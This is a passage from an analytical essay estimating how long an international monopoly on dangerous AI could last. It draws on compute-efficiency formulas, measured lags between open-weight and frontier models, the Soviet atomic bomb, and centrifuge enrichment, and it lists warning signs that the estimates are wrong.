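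The longest estimates come from the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan keeps AI research open to scrutiny while trying to slow the discovery of better algorithms. One participant in the discussion suggested restricting compute much more heavily instead, and thought that this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

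For outsiders with 10,000 chips and a target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a gain of 15 to 30 years would require g between about 1.3 and 1.1. But superintelligence may take far more compute. If it took a thousand times more, the same gain would require g between 2.0 and 1.4, close to the earlier range for such outsiders. Part of the disagreement between people who expect a few years and those who expect decades may therefore be about the target rather than how fast methods improve.

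The plan's supporters are also confident about finding chips. In a summary, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare, and add that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. They may be right, but a covert project could end the holding time for a fixed capability without keeping pace. The world's stock should pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1% of that would be 500,000. Those chips could train the model assumed here in less than ten months. For a target a thousand times higher, they would need about seven years at g = 3 and ten and a half at g = 2. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and is still very uncertain about them.

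Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the most explicit model of how long a pause between two rivals could last. The follower in the model is six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn as the gap closes. If a is the speed of its own research, G the gap, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning, it catches up after

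ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. This supports using a lower rate for outsiders once the leader has stopped or become secretive. But Gan also assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so by the end of the second year, a follower that secretly resumed development would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

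The agreement can fail before anyone cheats. As the catch-up time gets shorter, each country has to pay for more monitoring to deter the other, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

The values that Gan gives to survival, control and monitoring are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The catch-up time shrinks in this model because computing power grows, so it would not shrink under a regime that stopped that growth. The result is still a useful warning about the other estimates here, which assume that members keep to the agreement until an outsider succeeds. A member that expects its rival to be able to catch up within a few months may leave well before then.

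## Checking the estimate against observed lags and past monopolies

We can check the formula's predictions against how long AI developers have taken to catch up with one another and how long other states took to build nuclear weapons after the US did.

### How far followers trail the leaders

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year. The longest lead since then, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The companies that traded the lead could all afford frontier training runs. If a monopoly left even one such company outside, its lead would probably last weeks or months.

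Open-weight models are a better guide to outsiders with less compute. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient because the open model only had to outscore the leader in 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

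For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That beat GPT-5, which scored 150.0 the previous August, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November. By the strict standard, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew every day until a better open model appeared.

The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model seemed about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included tests that nobody outside could train for. *How far behind are open models* found a similar difference across 17 tests. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high,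 because some closed developers had seen parts of those tests and outside hosting companies may have run the open models badly.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short exercises, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, but on a simulated attack against a company network it did only as well as one released seven months earlier. AISI warns against extending these results to other capabilities. They also don't show that open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

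| Measurement | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict standard) |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | open-weight models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | open-weight models | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, general capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

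Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result from October, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, and an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This finding is consistent with the earlier estimate that it would be many years before a single gaming card could train a dangerous model, because someone with far more hardware trained those small models and the card only has to run them. But it means that once outsiders train and publish a dangerous model, ordinary computers may be able to run something similar within about a year.

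### What the formula would have predicted

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the American ones, although the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If China's compute stayed constant, a 16-fold gap would take 2.5 years to close at g = 3 and 14 months at g = 10. If China's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for all computing capacity, the lag at g = 10 would be about ten months.

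That is still longer than the observed lag, but national totals are a poor measure of training budgets because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. If the Chinese developers' best training runs were a sixth as large as the American ones instead of a sixteenth, the formula would give the observed six and a half months.

Comparing individual models gives a more direct check. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and came out 21 months later. At g = 3, the formula predicts a lag of 20 months. But DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4, so a model with the same compute as DeepSeek-V3 could probably have matched GPT-4 earlier, which suggests that g is above 3.

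The formula does much worse on a later pair of models. In May 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index with about an eighth of the training compute. The formula predicts a wait of 11 months at g = 10, but DeepSeek took three. DeepSeek already had a strong base model when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it was not waiting for training to become cheaper. Anyone using Claude's training compute as C would therefore have overestimated the holding time.

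Many of the lags in the table probably have little to do with a shortage of compute and instead reflect how long a capable company with enough chips takes to learn a method, train a model and release it. The formula includes no time for learning the method, so if outsiders have enough chips from the start, it is safer to expect a delay of several months than none.

### How secrecy could lengthen or shorten the lag

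Outsiders facing a closed project would lose most of what today's followers learn from the leaders, so they should take longer to catch up, especially if they had only hidden chips.

Recent restrictions on Chinese developers provide some early evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Z.ai has missed its planned date for GLM-5.5. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips overseas. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, up from three to six.

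The evidence is weak so far, since the American rule on overseas chips took effect only on 19 November 2026 and models are often late for other reasons. Politicians also have a stake in how China's progress is explained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, while Moonshot credits its own designs. If the lag grows over the next year, that would support the lower rates suggested earlier for outsiders facing a secretive project.

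A closed project's lead could also be shorter than the observed lags. A rival that stole the model could end the monopoly within days. A government that feared for its survival might spend far more than today's companies can, and would have no reason to announce its success. Published lags measure the time between releases, so they exclude any model that its owner keeps secret.

The average lag can also differ from the lag in the one capability that matters. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models in a coding comparison. A week later, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the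 average lag understates the risk if a single success is enough to cause the harm.

Followers may even lead on a narrow task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a test by the security company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. None of the five closed models did better. The test was small and included no Anthropic models, so it doesn't show that China leads in hacking, but it is a good reason to measure the lag on the dangerous capability itself.

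### The atomic monopoly

The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Many of the project's scientists disagreed. In June 1945, seven at its Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report, which predicted that other countries could overcome the American head start within three or four years of the first demonstration. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

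In the terms of the formula, Groves underestimated A, the resources that outsiders could gather. He based his estimate on his low opinion of Soviet industry and on the fact that Britain and the US had bought up most of the rich uranium ore then known, but he gave too little weight to what a determined state could do with poor ore. The Soviet government mined it in Central Asia and eastern Europe, where the work killed or harmed a great many people. Soviet teams had also found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought had saved about a year.

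Espionage shortened the wait as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without this intelligence by 1951 or 1952, six or seven years after Hiroshima. Espionage saved perhaps two or three years, but without it Groves's estimate would still have been more than a decade too long.

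The bombing of Hiroshima also showed every government that the weapon worked. Stalin had supported only a modest research effort during the war, but two weeks after Hiroshima he created a special committee with almost unlimited powers to build a bomb. That same month, the American government published the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of producing the material for a bomb without revealing the design. Soviet scientists no longer had to persuade anyone that the project was worth its cost, and they knew which approaches had succeeded.

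The Franck Report came closest because it started from what other countries could do. Soviet physicists already understood the basic science, and such a large country was unlikely to lack uranium. Its accuracy was still partly luck, because it did not account for Fuchs, and without espionage its estimate of three or four years would have been too short. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until October 1952. Even people who knew a great deal about the design needed years to build reactors and factories.

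American intelligence misjudged Soviet progress even with more recent information. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test. Governments that hold an AI monopoly should therefore be careful about treating a lack of evidence of outsiders' progress as a sign that they are far behind.

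### A more efficient way to enrich uranium

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, so a state that wants to build one from uranium has to concentrate that isotope. The Manhattan Project did this partly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Each barrier enriches the gas slightly, and the pumps use a huge amount of electricity. A centrifuge spins the gas at high speed instead, and each machine separates the isotopes much more effectively than a single barrier does.

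Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, and a modern centrifuge about 50. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. Doing that work over a year requires a constant supply of about 1.4 megawatts with diffusion, but only 29 kilowatts with centrifuges, about as much as 25 American homes use. In practice, diffusion plants were far larger than this figure implies because the process needs so many stages. A state can build a centrifuge plant small enough to hide in an ordinary building or underground.

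Pakistan shows how this widened access. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan benefited from both the theft and the centrifuge's efficiency, since stolen plans for a diffusion plant would have been of little use to a country that could not afford to build one.

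The fiftyfold energy saving from centrifuges took about 40 years to reach Pakistan, which corresponds to an efficiency rate of only g = 1.1. AI training would achieve the same saving in 3.6 years at g = 3, and in 1.7 years at g = 10. Inspectors had decades to adapt to centrifuges, but an AI regime might have to adapt to an equally large change before its members had finished negotiating the response.

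### Where the comparison with software fails

The four years that the Soviet Union took to build an atomic bomb after receiving the plans are no guide to how long an AI project's monopoly would last after its model was stolen. The Soviets still needed uranium or plutonium for each bomb, whereas someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it and can copy it at almost no cost.

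Outsiders would also start from a stronger position than the Soviet Union did in 1945. The Soviet Union had to find uranium ore and build a nuclear industry, while a state outside an AI monopoly may already own a million suitable chips. A successful training run would also leave no trace like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, and its owner could use the model for months without announcing it.

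Two differences would help an AI monopoly last longer than the nuclear one. Uranium is scattered around the world, while new AI chips come from a few factories. Physicists in 1945 also knew exactly what a bomb was and roughly how to build one, whereas outsiders would not know the dangerous AI capability that well after an early halt.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Governments could revise an estimate every few months as new evidence arrives, provided they know which input the evidence affects.

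The clearest warning would be a model that passes the danger test with much less training compute than the regime expected. Suppose the regime starts with a target, C, of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and assumes that the requirement falls by a factor of g = 3 each year. After a year, it expects the requirement to be about 1.7 × 10²⁷, but testers find a model that passes after only 5 × 10²⁶. Either C was about three times too high from the start, or g is 10 rather than 3. Outsiders with 10,000 chips would have to wait another 1.3 years before a one-year run was enough if only C was wrong, but seven months if g was. Inspectors can't tell which from one model, so they should keep looking for the model that passes with the least compute. If that minimum continues to fall tenfold a year, the regime's estimate of g was too low.

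If the model passes only after a very long run or with a new scaffold, the estimator should instead raise E, the allowance for extra inference. If outsiders already have the model, the holding time is over and the estimate needs no revision. The holding time for hacking may be nearly over. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

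Unexplained chip purchases should raise A. Suppose an estimate allows for 10,000 hidden chips, and auditors then find a company that cannot account for 5,000 more. If investigators detect only a quarter of all diversion, as Epoch AI's researchers guessed for smuggling, the real addition may be 20,000. Outsiders who could bring all 30,000 together would reach the target a year sooner at g = 3, and 19 months sooner at g = 2. If such purchases continue, the estimator should also raise the yearly growth of the outside stock. The explanation may be innocent, since companies lose track of equipment and some buyers are secretive for commercial reasons, but a buyer who hides the chips' final location deserves an early inspection.

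A group of researchers who stop publishing may have joined a secret programme. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. AI researchers also stop publishing because they change jobs or because their company guards its methods, so one group's silence is weak evidence of a secret programme. It would be more worrying if specialists in efficient training all disappeared from one country's conferences while someone there was buying chips.

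This should raise g, because more skilled people are working on the problem than the estimate assumed. For outsiders with only hidden chips, raising g from 2 to 3 shortens the wait by more than a third. If the missing researchers had worked for the sanctioned project, the estimator should also raise L, the factor for leaks, since they may have taken its methods with them.
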